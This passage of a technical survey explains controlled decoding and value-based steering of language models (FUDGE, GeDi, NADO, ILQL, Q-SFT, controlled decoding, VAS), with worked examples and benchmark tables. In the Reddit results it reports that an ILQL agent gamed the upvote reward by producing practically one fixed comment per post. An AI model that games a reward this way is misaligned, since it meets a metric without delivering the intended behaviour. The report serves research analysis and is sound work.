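The fine-tuned topic model often repeated the listed words, which also explains its low perplexity. Yang and Klein had built its training set from GPT2-Medium's own output so that fine-tuning wouldn't pull the model towards a different kind of text. But language models repeat themselves more than people do, and Yang and Klein suspect that training on this output made the repetition worse. FUDGE's classifiers learned from the same samples but didn't pass on the repetition, because they only adjust probabilities that the original model supplies.

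That is a hypothesis, and the baseline had other disadvantages. In training, each text was paired with a single word that appeared later in it. At test time the baseline was given a whole list of words, so Yang and Klein computed the logits once per word and averaged them, a method they call ad hoc. The couplet baseline had to learn metre, rhyme and sentence endings together from samples with almost no correct couplets, whereas FUDGE learned them separately.

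Neither baseline was trained only on successful outputs or with reinforcement learning, although the program that checked couplets could have served as a reward. The formality task had no fine-tuned baseline because there were no formal translations to train on. FUDGE therefore beat a model that learned to follow labels from unfiltered samples, but it was not tested against stronger forms of fine-tuning.

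### Combining attributes

FUDGE used a separate classifier for each of the three couplet conditions (metre, rhyme and sentence endings) and added their log-probabilities to the base model's. Adding log-probabilities multiplies the probabilities, which is exact only if the conditions are independent given the prefix. That is, once the prefix is known, learning whether the text will meet one condition doesn't change the chance that it will meet the others. Yang and Klein judged this roughly true of the three conditions.

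Multiplying the probabilities from separate classifiers fails when attributes overlap, because it counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose the shop wants replies that are both polite and formal, and every archived reply that is one is also the other. The base model is equally likely to begin with "Hello" or "Hey". After "Hello", 60% of replies are polite and formal, and after "Hey", 30% are. The correct odds are 2 to 1, so "Hello" should get 67%. Multiplying the two classifiers' probabilities gives "Hello" a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and "Hey" a weight of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so "Hello" gets 80%. A third classifier for a near-synonym such as "courteous" would raise that to 89%.

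Conflicting attributes cause a worse error. Suppose the shop wants replies that are both short and complete. After one candidate token, half of the replies are short and half are complete, but none are both. After another, 40% are short, 40% are complete and 30% are both. FUDGE multiplies the two attribute probabilities, which gives 0.25 for the first token and 0.16 for the second, so it would favour the first even though that token never leads to a reply with both attributes.

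Yang and Klein acknowledge that the independence assumption is doubtful for topic words, because a text that mentions one planet is likely to mention another. A text also doesn't need to contain every word on the list to be on topic, so they scaled down the sum as if only four words, chosen at random, had to appear. Using eight words instead of four raised the topic score from 0.59 to 0.76 and perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5.

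In *Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots*, Glandorf, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe a chatbot that must use several grammatical forms in one reply, such as a superlative and a negated "would". At each step they use only the highest discriminator score instead of the sum, because most forms take up a few words and the model can produce them one after another.

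### Turning up the strength

Counting an attribute twice squares its probability. Developers who want stronger steering sometimes do something similar on purpose by multiplying the classifier's logits by a constant. Both depart from Bayes' rule and, as in the earlier formality example, can merely shift the mix of formal replies.

The problem affects the whole reply. Under Bayes' rule, the intermediate estimates of the chance that the reply will end up formal cancel, so two formal replies keep the same relative odds as under the base model. Once a constant distorts these chances, the rescaling at each step no longer matches the previous step's value, and the intermediate chances don't cancel. A formal reply then loses probability because, halfway through, it looked unlikely to end up formal.

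If the classifier gives finished texts graded scores, a legitimate way to steer harder is to raise each finished text's score to a power and train the predictor on the average of the results. The shortcut instead raises the average score to a power, which gives a different number.

Krause and colleagues nevertheless found that an exponent above 1 was the most important part of their rule for controlling generation. A real classifier can be underconfident, especially on short prefixes, and a constant exponent may partly correct for that. But its value is then tuned on examples rather than derived from probability theory. For dialogue, *ECO Decoding* (2025) bases the strength of control on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, to balance control against fluency.

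### GeDi, DIRECTOR and NADO

FUDGE computes attribute scores by running its classifier once for every candidate token, while three related designs score the whole vocabulary at once.

GeDi uses a class-conditional language model, which writes a given kind of text when a label precedes the prompt. It runs this model on the same prefix with the desired label and with the opposite one, then uses Bayes' rule to classify each possible next token from the two sets of probabilities. Anything the two runs have in common cancels. For example, a model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both "positive" and "negative", so the word gets no boost.

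Krause and colleagues tested the cancellation by using a model trained on film reviews to steer GPT-2 as it continued openings from books. When the review model wrote positive text by itself, raters thought 61% of it resembled a film review, compared with 2% when the model only guided GPT-2. In a second test, guidance lowered average toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, with no loss of linguistic quality.

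In principle, GeDi's score also estimates the probability that the finished text will fit the label, because each training label describes a whole text. However, GeDi divides the log-probabilities by the length of the prefix, which makes it more robust on texts of varying length but means the score is no longer exactly that probability.

*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) builds the classifier into the generator by adding a second output layer to a 400-million-parameter dialogue model. The original layer gives the probability of each possible next token, and the new one estimates the probability that the text would belong to the desired class if that token were added. Each training text shows only one next token per position, so only one of the new layer's thousands of outputs gets a label there, and training the others towards 0.5 helped.

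Given toxic prompts, the unsteered model produced safe replies 60.7% of the time, according to an independent classifier. FUDGE raised this to 62.8% and DIRECTOR to 90.3%. The two were much closer at avoiding contradictions, with FUDGE at 88.0% and DIRECTOR at 92.1%. Arora and colleagues let FUDGE rerank only the top 10 tokens, compared with 200 in its original tests, which may partly explain its weak result on safety. More importantly, DIRECTOR trains both layers together and changes the language model's weights. A variant that kept the language model frozen reached only 77.5% on safety, so much of DIRECTOR's advantage there came from a kind of fine-tuning.

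Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022) kept the base model frozen but changed where the labels come from in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*. In their method, NADO, the base model generates samples, an oracle (any yes/no check on a finished text) labels them, and an auxiliary model learns to predict from each prefix the probability that the finished text will pass. This probability is the value function when the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise.

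NADO also trains its scores to be consistent, meaning that the score of a prefix should equal the average score one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. If every score is within 10% of the true one but the scores aren't consistent, the bound on the KL divergence between the ideal distribution and the steered one grows with length and is about 9.7 nats for a text of 50 tokens. With exact consistency, the bound is 0.19 nats at any length, because the intermediate scores cancel and only the first and last errors remain. Training can only approach exact consistency, but it offers a way to limit how much error builds up from token to token.

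Meng and colleagues criticise FUDGE for multiplying two probabilities that come from different distributions. They repeated its translation experiment with their own method, NADO, using the same formality classifier as the oracle. NADO got a BLEU score of about 21, against FUDGE's 17.96, and its output was slightly more formal (0.52 to 0.54, against 0.51). The criticism applies to that experiment, in which FUDGE's classifier had learned from sentences written by other people, but not to the couplet and topic experiments, where the training text came from the base model. The difference in scores may also reflect the models' inputs, since NADO's auxiliary model takes the Spanish sentence as well as the English prefix.

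NADO's oracle can also test several conditions at once, so the conditions don't need to be independent. In one experiment, the model had to write a sentence using a set of given words, and the oracle accepted only sentences that contained all of them. Coverage of the words rose from 87.0% to 97.1%.

Rare attributes are harder because almost every sample gets the label 0. Meng and colleagues use a partly trained NADO to find more successes, then correct the training weights for the altered sampling. In *DiNADO*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report that the original method still has vanishing gradients when success is improbable, so the auxiliary model hardly learns, and that the few layers it adds are too limited. Their redesign can be combined with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of extra weights.

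### Future discriminators since 2025

Language teaching has become one of the main areas for testing future discriminators, since a tutor must hold a natural conversation in language the learner can follow. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, used FUDGE to steer the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 for learners of Japanese. Their discriminator predicts the difficulty level of the finished sentence. Learners understood 83.3% of the steered replies, compared with 39.4% when the model had only a simple prompt. Using a detailed prompt or picking the easiest of five replies is a fairer comparison, and each reached 58.3%. Only six people took part, with 36 replies per method, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

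Jin and colleagues mix the two sets of logits, with weight λ on the discriminator and 1 − λ on the base model (this λ isn't the steering strength defined earlier). Raising λ strengthens the discriminator and also shrinks the base model's preferences. At their setting of 0.8, a token 100 times less likely than another under the base model becomes only 2.5 times less likely before the discriminator has any effect. They discard all but the top 50 candidates, which they suspect kept the text fluent. Fluency fell sharply when λ was above 0.9.

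Glandorf and colleagues found that grammar classifiers trained on synthetic sentences lost 62 percentage points of precision when tested on real dialogues, and those trained on hand-assembled examples lost 17. Only 28 of the 53 classifiers were precise enough to keep. With discriminators of the same design, the steered Llama 3 model included 59.3% of the requested forms.

In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) report that the best earlier result on this task came from the same group's hybrid of FUDGE and fine-tuning, which was 87% accurate with one requested form and 50% with six. McCurdy and colleagues replace the trained discriminators with short programs. For "enjoy" followed by a verb in "-ing", a quick check during generation looks for the word "enjoy", and a stricter one parses the finished sentence. The method extends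 many partial replies in parallel and copies the promising ones. On five grammatical forms, it raised the accuracy of a model with half a billion parameters from 58% to 98%. When a program can verify an attribute, training a discriminator to forecast it may not be worthwhile, just as Hafez did not need one for rhyme.

Style is harder to put into a program. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a FUDGE-based system that scores each extended prefix for clickbait and uses the score to lower the probability of tokens that lead towards exaggeration, without banning any.

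Some safety systems forecast how a response will turn out but don't use the forecast to reweight tokens. *ForeSight* (2026) trains a predictor on the model's internal activations after the first generated token. The training labels record whether the model's own complete response was harmful, so the training data match the model being monitored, as in NADO. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, argue that filters which reject suspicious prompts block many requests that would have received a safe answer. They let the model begin its answer and stop it only if the partial text becomes harmful.

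## Implicit Q-learning from recorded text

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts how a text will end if its writer makes good choices from that point on, whereas a future discriminator predicts how it will end if the writer carries on as usual. ILQL learns this from a fixed set of recorded texts with rewards attached, such as the shop's archive of past conversations, with no new conversations during training. Researchers call this setting offline reinforcement learning. It suits dialogue because online training needs either a very large number of conversations with real people or a realistic simulator of them.

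Most archives contain mostly mediocre conversations. One of the shop's agents might have opened well, by asking for a photo of the broken parcel, but then argued about the refund, while another opened badly but handled the refund well. Copying either conversation, or even the best tenth of the archive, reproduces one of the mistakes. A learner that judges each move by what could follow it can in principle combine the good halves into a conversation that isn't in the archive. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this stitching.

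### One step of improvement or many

Snell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that should write positive film reviews. In their example, good reviews tend to start with "The movie was" and bad ones with "The movie wasn't", but the very best also start with "The movie wasn't". Suppose, using invented numbers, that every review starting with "The movie was" gets a reward of 0.6. Of those starting with "The movie wasn't", one in ten gets 1 ("The movie wasn't just good, it was the film of the year") and the rest get 0.

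A one-step method values each token at the average reward of the recorded texts that contain it at that point. "Was" gets 0.6 and "wasn't" gets 0.1, so the method picks "was" and receives a reward of 0.6. It chooses the current token well, but it values that token as if the writers of the recorded texts would choose every later token.

A multi-step method works backwards from the end. A good choice after "The movie wasn't" can earn a reward of 1, so the method first gives that prefix a value of 1. One token earlier, after "The movie", "wasn't" then has a higher value than "was". Each such backup adds another step of improvement over the recorded behaviour.

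Snell and colleagues count FUDGE among the one-step methods. Their criticism applies to any predictor of the plain average reward, but not to the soft value. At η = 0.1, the soft value of "wasn't" is 0.77, which exceeds 0.6. But the rollout formula for the soft value gives too high an estimate in conversation, because the model doesn't control the customer's replies. ILQL therefore uses one loss to average over what the customer might say and another to favour the best of what the model might say.

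### The losses in order

The first loss trains the Q-function on each recorded token z and the prefix s before it:

L_Q = ( R + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, z) )²

Here s′ is the next prefix in the recording and R is the reward for this token, which is zero except at the end of a turn. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Snell and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 50 tokens away counts for about 60% of its value. If z ends the model's turn, s′ includes the customer's answer. The average minimizes squared error, so Q averages over customers' favorable and unfavorable answers.

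Ordinary Q-learning would replace V(s′) with the highest Q-value of any next token. But for most prefixes, the archive contains only one or a few next tokens out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The network's Q-values for the rest are guesses, and taking the maximum selects the most inflated one. That error then enters the target for the previous token, and so on back to the start of the text.

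ILQL avoids this by training V only on the Q-values of tokens that do appear in the archive. The second loss makes V lean towards the better ones:

L_V = | τ − 1(u < 0) | · u², where u = Q(s, z) − V(s)

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. An error therefore has weight τ when V is too low and 1 − τ when V is too high. The value that minimises this loss is the τ-expectile, as defined in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), which ILQL adapts to language. At τ = 0.5 the weights are equal and the expectile is the ordinary average. At τ = 0.9 an underestimate has nine times the weight of an overestimate, which raises V.

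For the prefix "The movie wasn't", the outcomes are 1 with a probability of 10% and 0 with a probability of 90%. The loss is smallest where the upward and downward pulls balance:

0.1 · τ · (1 − V) = 0.9 · (1 − τ) · V

| τ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

With outcomes of 0 and 1, the expectile multiplies the odds of success by τ/(1 − τ). As τ approaches 1, V approaches the best outcome in the data but never exceeds it. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that offline learning can improve on its data without maximising over actions the data don't support.

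Snell and colleagues used values of τ between 0.7 and 0.9 for dialogue and 0.6 for Reddit comments, so a single backup gives a value well below the maximum. But the bias toward the maximum accumulates because the loss applies at every token. If the same 10% chance of success depends on two token choices in a row, each with a probability of about 0.32, V at τ = 0.7 is 0.27, compared with 0.21 when it depends on one choice.

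Raising τ further makes V less reliable, because V then depends on a few high Q-values, which may be overestimates. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high τ cut the total return of the original, non-language algorithm by 16.2%.

The third loss deals with tokens missing from the archive. Training can ignore their Q-values, but the decoder can't, because it needs a score for every candidate. ILQL therefore adds a conservatism term:

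−α · log( exp Q(s, z) / Σ_z′ exp Q(s, z′) )

This loss raises the Q-value of the recorded token relative to the others. It is the same cross-entropy loss that trains ordinary language models, with Q-values in place of logits. As a side effect, Q also reflects how common each token is in the archive, and the larger α is, the more Q behaves like a language model.

Two further measures keep errors from compounding. The value model has two separately initialised Q heads (small output networks on a shared transformer), and ILQL uses the lower of their two estimates because the two are unlikely to both overestimate the same token's value. ILQL also takes the Q-values in L_V from a slowly updated copy, the target network, whose weights move 0.5% of the way towards the current ones at each update. Without this copy, Q and V would each be trained towards a target that shifts abruptly whenever the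 other changes.

### The decoding rule

At decoding time, ILQL adjusts each token's log-probability by its advantage, the amount by which Q exceeds V:

log π(z | s) = log π_β(z | s) + λ · ( Q(s, z) − V(s) ) + constant

V(s) cancels in the rescaling, so V matters only during training. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists exp(λQ) and exp(λ(Q − V)) as the weights for two different methods, but they give the same probabilities for the same Q. The original implicit Q-learning algorithm instead uses its values to train a separate policy, an approach Snell and colleagues found somewhat unstable with language models.

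Snell and colleagues made the model π_β by fine-tuning GPT-2 on the same recorded text, so ILQL is fine-tuning followed by steering. They also report π_β's scores as the plain fine-tuning baseline, and the difference between those and ILQL's scores is what the steering adds.

The rule resembles the exact rule for KL-regularised steering, but it uses ILQL's V instead of the soft value. V depends on τ, which is fixed during training. As τ approaches 1, an ending seen once in a thousand texts counts as much towards V as one seen every time. The operator can still change λ during decoding, but this doesn't change the values.

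With weak steering, this can mislead. In the film example, suppose "was" and "wasn't" are equally likely under π_β, and ILQL gives each its full maximum as its value, 0.6 for "was" and 1 for "wasn't". At λ = 1, the decoder picks "wasn't" 60% of the time but reaches the excellent ending in only 23% of those cases, because λ is too small to make it reliably choose the words that lead there. The average reward is 0.38, barely above the 0.35 without steering, while soft values would give 0.46. At λ = 10, the decoder almost always reaches the excellent ending after "wasn't", and ILQL's average reward is 0.99, compared with 0.94 for soft values, which keep the text closer to π_β. Snell and colleagues mostly used strong steering, with λ at 4 or more in dialogue.

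### Results on GPT-2 small

Snell and colleagues (2022) ran all their experiments on the smallest version of GPT-2. Their one-step baseline is ILQL with τ = 0.5, which removes the upward bias in the value estimates, so comparing it with ILQL at higher τ isolates the effect of that bias. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Task and reward | Fine-tuning (π_β) | Filtered fine-tuning | One-step | ILQL |
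|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle, human games | −2.61 | −2.38 | −2.23 | −2.13 |
| Visual Dialogue, standard | −5.25 | −5.07 | −5.14 | −5.21 |
| Visual Dialogue, "y/n" | −10.85 | −7.48 | −5.91 | −5.57 |
| Visual Dialogue, conservative "y/n" | −15.16 | −9.13 | −7.63 | −6.57 |
| Reddit, toxicity | −3.51 | −0.74 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reddit, real upvotes | 4.87 | 7.06 | 6.23 | 9.83 |

In Wordle, the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word, learns after each guess which letters are right, and loses 1 point for each wrong guess. Snell and colleagues first built an artificial dataset on which one-step methods should fail. A strong player supplied 9% of the games. Another 45.5% began with the strong player's two opening guesses and then repeated them, and a mediocre player supplied the rest. About five in six games with the strong opening therefore ended badly, so the opening's average value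 was low. ILQL ranked the optimal guesses above the alternatives more often than the one-step method did.

Snell and colleagues then used 214,930 games that people had posted on Twitter. The posts showed only the coloured feedback, so the researchers filled in words that fitted it. ILQL beat the one-step method by a tenth of a guess. A hand-written strategy that picks the most informative word each time scored −1.75, better than any of the learned players.

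In Visual Dialogue, the model asks questions about a picture and loses a point for every turn until a second system can identify the picture well enough from the answers. On this standard reward, all four methods score within about 0.2 of each other, with filtered fine-tuning slightly ahead. The recorded questions were already close to ideal for identifying the picture, so there was little to improve.

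The "y/n" reward subtracts 2 points whenever the other speaker answers just "yes" or "no". Such answers are common in the recorded dialogues, and the model has to predict which of its questions will get them. With steering, the model loses half as many points as the fine-tuned model. The one-step method also achieves most of that gain, and the remaining difference of 0.34 is modest given error margins of about 0.13 on each score. Making V more optimistic by raising τ didn't help, since the best result came at τ = 0.7, the lowest value tried on this task. The multi-step method has a clearer advantage on the conservative version of the reward, which also penalises evasive answers such as "I can't tell". However, the agent trained on that version wrote some odd dialogues, including one in which it asked twice for the colour of people's shirts and trousers.

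The best "y/n" score came from choosing the token with the highest Q-value and ignoring π_β, rather than from the decoding rule. The best score with π_β included was −5.69. On Wordle, choosing tokens by Q-value alone scored −6.00, which means every guess was wrong. The difference is probably due to the weight on the conservatism term, which was 1.0 in Visual Dialogue, enough for Q to also work as a language model, and 0.0001 on Wordle.

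### What the Reddit scores hide

For the Reddit experiments, ILQL learned from 4 million comments. In the toxicity task, a filter gave each comment a reward of 0, −5 or −10. In the upvote task, a comment received a reward of 10 if its real score was positive and 0 otherwise. A separately trained classifier judged the newly generated comments.

Filtered fine-tuning did worse on toxicity because it copies whatever passed the filter, including comments that passed by luck. To test this, Snell and colleagues randomly relabelled the moderately toxic comments as clean or highly toxic. Filtered fine-tuning's score fell from −0.74 to −1.61, while ILQL's stayed at 0.0. A Q-function averages over noisy labels, so it learns to rate such comments as risky.

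But a model that hardly varies its output can easily get a perfect score, so the fairest comparison holds variety constant, measured by the entropy of the comments. With about 80 nats of entropy each, ILQL scored −0.12 on toxicity and filtered fine-tuning −0.74, so ILQL's advantage there doesn't come from less varied output. In a small user study, people rated 12 of 158 comments from filtered fine-tuning as toxic and 4 of 164 from ILQL at λ = 4, which is consistent with the filter's scores.

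The upvote result is much weaker than it looks. ILQL scored 9.83 at λ = 32, but its entropy there was 0.18 nats, which means it produced practically one fixed comment for each post. At λ = 1 it scored 6.29 with an entropy of 39 nats, and filtered fine-tuning beat it on both measures, with 7.06 and 101 nats. The one-step method's score of 6.23 also comes from λ = 1, where the two steering methods are about equal. Their scores diverge only as λ rises, and at λ = 8 ILQL scored 9.05 while the one-step method fell to 0.09.

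When Snell and colleagues ran the upvote-trained agent's comments through the toxicity filter, the scores averaged exactly −5.00 with no spread, so the filter must have rated every comment moderately toxic. They didn't check the upvote scores against human judgments, because raters couldn't reliably judge which comments would be popular.

### What it costs

Training uses three transformers (π_β, the value model and its target network), while decoding uses two. Snell and colleagues say training takes about twice as long as supervised fine-tuning, and no run took more than three days on a single GPU.

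Scoring tokens was much faster than scoring whole utterances. An earlier system, CHAI, samples several complete utterances and picks the one with the highest value. It matched ILQL's −5.57 on the "y/n" reward but took 12.1 seconds per dialogue, compared with 5.1 for ILQL, and its results depended more on the choice of settings. A version of ILQL that also chose among complete utterances took 22.1 seconds and scored −5.89.

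### LMRL-Gym

*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of eight multi-turn tasks for comparing such methods directly. Five are text versions of games, and in the other three a language model plays the other person in a conversation. The maze game and the text navigation game (moving objects around a house) each have one version that states the player's position and one that hides it. All the trained models are versions of GPT-2. In the table, 0 is the lowest possible return, 50 is the average in the recorded data and 100 is the maximum. "Monte Carlo" is a one-step method that predicts the remaining reward directly from the recordings and uses that prediction to steer.

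| Task | Fine-tuning | Filtered fine-tuning | Monte Carlo | ILQL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position shown | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Maze, position hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |
| Navigation, position shown | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| Navigation, position hidden | 49.7 | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
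| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

ILQL beats filtered fine-tuning in nine of the ten rows. It also beats PPO in six, although PPO could gather up to 100,000 fresh samples and ILQL trained only on the recordings. Abdulhai and colleagues saw instabilities in their PPO training, so a better-tuned run might have closed some of those gaps. PPO is far ahead on endgames, where a player can learn a great deal by trying out moves.

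ILQL clearly beats the simpler Monte Carlo method on mazes and navigation, but loses to it on endgames and on all three conversation tasks, which are the closest to what a shop would want. On chess, endgames and Car Dealer, ILQL scored below the average of its training data. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that learning from backed-up values may be harder to scale to complex language.

Conversations may also offer fewer chances to stitch recorded examples together. In a maze game whose text gives the player's position, many recorded games pass through recognisably the same situation, so the good half of one game can connect to the good half of another. In a conversation, the prefix is the whole history, and two long histories are almost never identical. The value model can combine them only if it learns to treat different histories as equivalent, and a GPT-2 model may not do that well.

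### Q-SFT

*Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) attributes ILQL's difficulties to its value heads, which start from random weights. ILQL therefore keeps the pretrained network's internal representations but discards its next-token probabilities, which contain much of what the network learned about language. Regression towards targets that change during training is also unstable in large networks.

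Their alternative, Q-SFT, stores the values in the token probabilities. It assumes the total reward never exceeds 1. For each recorded token, training computes a target w between 0 and 1, equal to the reward plus the discounted best value of the next step. Ordinary fine-tuning would push the recorded token's probability towards 1, whereas Q-SFT gives that token a weight of w and spreads the remaining 1 − w evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The trained probability p is then close to the token's frequency in the data multiplied by its value. Hong and colleagues prove that, for tokens with non-negligible values, p lies between that product and the true value, so it never overestimates the value.

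No extra heads are needed, and at decoding time the rule has the same shape as ILQL's:

π(z | s) ∝ π_β(z | s) · exp( λ · p(z | s) )

The rule gives rare tokens only a small boost, even when their values are high. If one token has a frequency of 0.5 and a value of 0.4, and another has a frequency of 0.02 and a value of 0.9, then p is about 0.2 for the first and 0.018 for the second. At λ = 10, the rule multiplies the common token's weight by 7.4 and the better token's by only 1.2. Q-SFT divides by the frequency when it backs up values, but not when it decodes.

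In tests with the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, Q-SFT averaged −13.1 on Twenty Questions, ILQL −14.2 and plain fine-tuning −17.3. The two value methods scored about the same on Wordle (−2.11 and −2.08), where both started from random weights and so had no pretraining to preserve. The gap was largest on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, tested with a larger model that also takes images. ILQL did worse than plain fine-tuning on four of the six task types, while Q-SFT beat both on all six. When Hong and colleagues cut the Twenty Questions data to a tenth and used larger versions of GPT-2, Q-SFT scored much higher than ILQL, which supports their explanation.

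Levine co-wrote the ILQL, LMRL-Gym and Q-SFT papers, and Snell co-wrote the first two, so these comparisons are not independent of ILQL. If anything, this makes the unfavourable results for ILQL more believable, but the evidence for Q-SFT's advantage still comes from its inventors' tests.

### Values for agents

Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses the expectile loss but mostly no longer steers individual tokens. The systems are agents that act over many turns by clicking, searching or sending messages, and the value function evaluates a whole action or plan.

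*Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) presents a method for guiding models such as GPT-4 that outsiders can use only through an API. Its value function is a small network with two hidden layers. The network reads a numerical summary of the conversation so far, the agent's next plan and a possible future, and estimates how likely that future is. The training data can come from a weak agent, because every recorded conversation shows what led to a good or bad outcome. In one example, the agent plans to persuade someone by citing a charity's credibility. The value function estimates a 40% chance that the listener will feel reassured and a 30% chance that they will find the claim too vague, and the agent then revises its plan in words. Hong and colleagues report better results than multi-turn reinforcement learning and prompting methods, with less computation.

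When the expectile loss uses τ above 0.5, each percentage estimates how likely an outcome is if the agent tries to bring it about. This is useful for good outcomes, but it overstates the risk of bad ones, such as losing the listener's trust, because the agent won't be trying to cause them.

In *Best-of-Q* (2026), a vision-language model proposes several actions and a Q-function trained with the expectile loss picks one. The paper gives stitching as its reason for preferring this loss to a one-step method. Stitching is more plausible here than in open conversation because different runs can return to the same screen. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) learns values for whole utterances in a similar way, but trains them into the agent's weights instead of using them to steer decoding.

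For dialogue, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) replaces the single predicted reward with a list of predictions about what the user will do. In the shop example, the list might give the probability that the customer replies, asks for a manager or accepts the refund. The shop could later check each prediction against its records.

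## Learning values from the model's own continuations

Implicit Q-learning fits values to text that people or other systems have already written. An operator who can run both the base model and the reward function can also train a value function on the base model's own replies. The reward function scores each finished reply, and the value function learns to predict that score from every prefix. The labels then reflect the continuations of the model being steered.

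Mudgal and colleagues call their version of this approach controlled decoding (CD). *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) presents a very similar method, VAS, developed independently. Both methods favour tokens with a high average reward. The exact rule for complete replies instead uses the soft value, which Zhou and colleagues designed their method, Q♯, to learn.

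### An objective for one token at a time

For each prefix s, Mudgal and colleagues look for the next-token distribution π that maximises

J(s; π) = λ · A(s; π) − KL( π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s) )

A(s; π) = Σ_z π(z | s) · V(s followed by z) − V(s)

Here V is the plain average of the final reward over the base model's continuations. The advantage A is the gain in average reward from drawing one token from π and leaving the rest of the reply to the base model. It is zero if π is the base model itself. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the objective has a single best solution:

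π(z | s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) · exp( λ · V(s followed by z) )

In the shop example, the rule at λ = 3 changes the probability of "not" after "That is" from 0.5 to 0.47, "your" from 0.3 to 0.06, and "awful" from 0.2 to 0.46. The chance of a polite reply rises from 0.51 to 0.71, an advantage of 0.20, and the KL divergence for this one token is 0.27 nats.

### CD-FUDGE and CD-Q

Mudgal and colleagues train V in two ways. The simpler one, CD-FUDGE, takes FUDGE's idea of giving every prefix the label of the whole text and extends it to any numerical reward. The base model writes a reply y, and the loss is

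½ · Σ_t ( V(first t tokens of y) − r(x, y) )²

A prefix that appears in many replies gets a value near their average reward, as with FUDGE's yes/no labels. Most long prefixes appear only once, so the network has to generalise from similar ones. Each label is also noisy. If half the continuations of a prefix are polite, a single label is either 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low.

Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity assumptions, standard gradient training on this loss converges to a stationary point of the loss computed with the true values as labels. At a stationary point, small changes to the weights no longer help, but the fit needn't be the best possible. The proof also requires the replies to come from the base model. The original FUDGE met that condition for couplets and topics but not for formality.

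CD-Q, the other training method, replaces the final reward with a Bellman target. For every prefix except a finished reply, the target is

Σ_z π_ref(z | s) · V(s followed by z)

and for a finished reply it is the reward. Suppose the sampled reply is "That is your problem". CD-FUDGE gives the prefix "That is" a label of 0. CD-Q gives it 0.51, the average of the three next-token values weighted by the base model's probabilities, provided the network already predicts those values correctly. At the start of training it doesn't. Correct values begin at the ends of replies, where the reward is known, and spread backwards from there.

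CD-Q's labels are therefore less noisy than CD-FUDGE's, but they are wrong wherever the network's own predictions are wrong. CD-Q also has the practical advantage that it can train on replies that didn't come from the base model, because its target already includes the base model's probabilities, though the trainer has to run the base model on every prefix to get them. Despite the Q in its name, CD-Q averages over next tokens where Q-learning would take the maximum, so it estimates how well the base model does, not how well a better policy could do. NADO's consistency condition is the same identity, but NADO uses it in addition to the labels.

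The experiments used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as the base model and a fine-tuned copy of it as the value function. One reward was the logarithm of the reply's length divided by 1,024 tokens. The others came from models of human preferences for helpful and harmless replies and for good summaries.

### Value augmented sampling

Han and colleagues train their value function with TD(λ), a form of temporal-difference learning in which λ is a mixing weight unrelated to the steering strength. The target for a prefix blends the network's predictions at later points in the same sampled reply with the final reward. When λ is 1, the target is the final reward alone, as in CD-FUDGE. When λ is 0, the target is the prediction one token later, which resembles CD-Q but uses only the sampled token instead of averaging over all possible next tokens. When λ is 0.95, a reward 50 tokens away makes up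 about 8% of the target.

The value network is separate from the base model and scores one extended prefix at a time. CD instead uses a network that outputs values for every token in the vocabulary in a single call per step. Han and colleagues had trouble training that design, which they attributed to the number of possible tokens. Scoring prefixes one by one is easier to learn but slower, so they score only the base model's k most probable tokens and give every other token the average of those k values. VAS can therefore still choose the other tokens, which FUDGE discards.

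More accurate values led to better steering. Han and colleagues measured accuracy by sampling ten completions of each held-out partial answer and comparing the average reward with the value network's prediction. As the training set grew from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the mean squared error fell from 0.852 to 0.676 and the reward of the steered model rose from 0.287 to 0.411. This comparison covers only three training runs, and the same reward model supplied both the labels and the final score.

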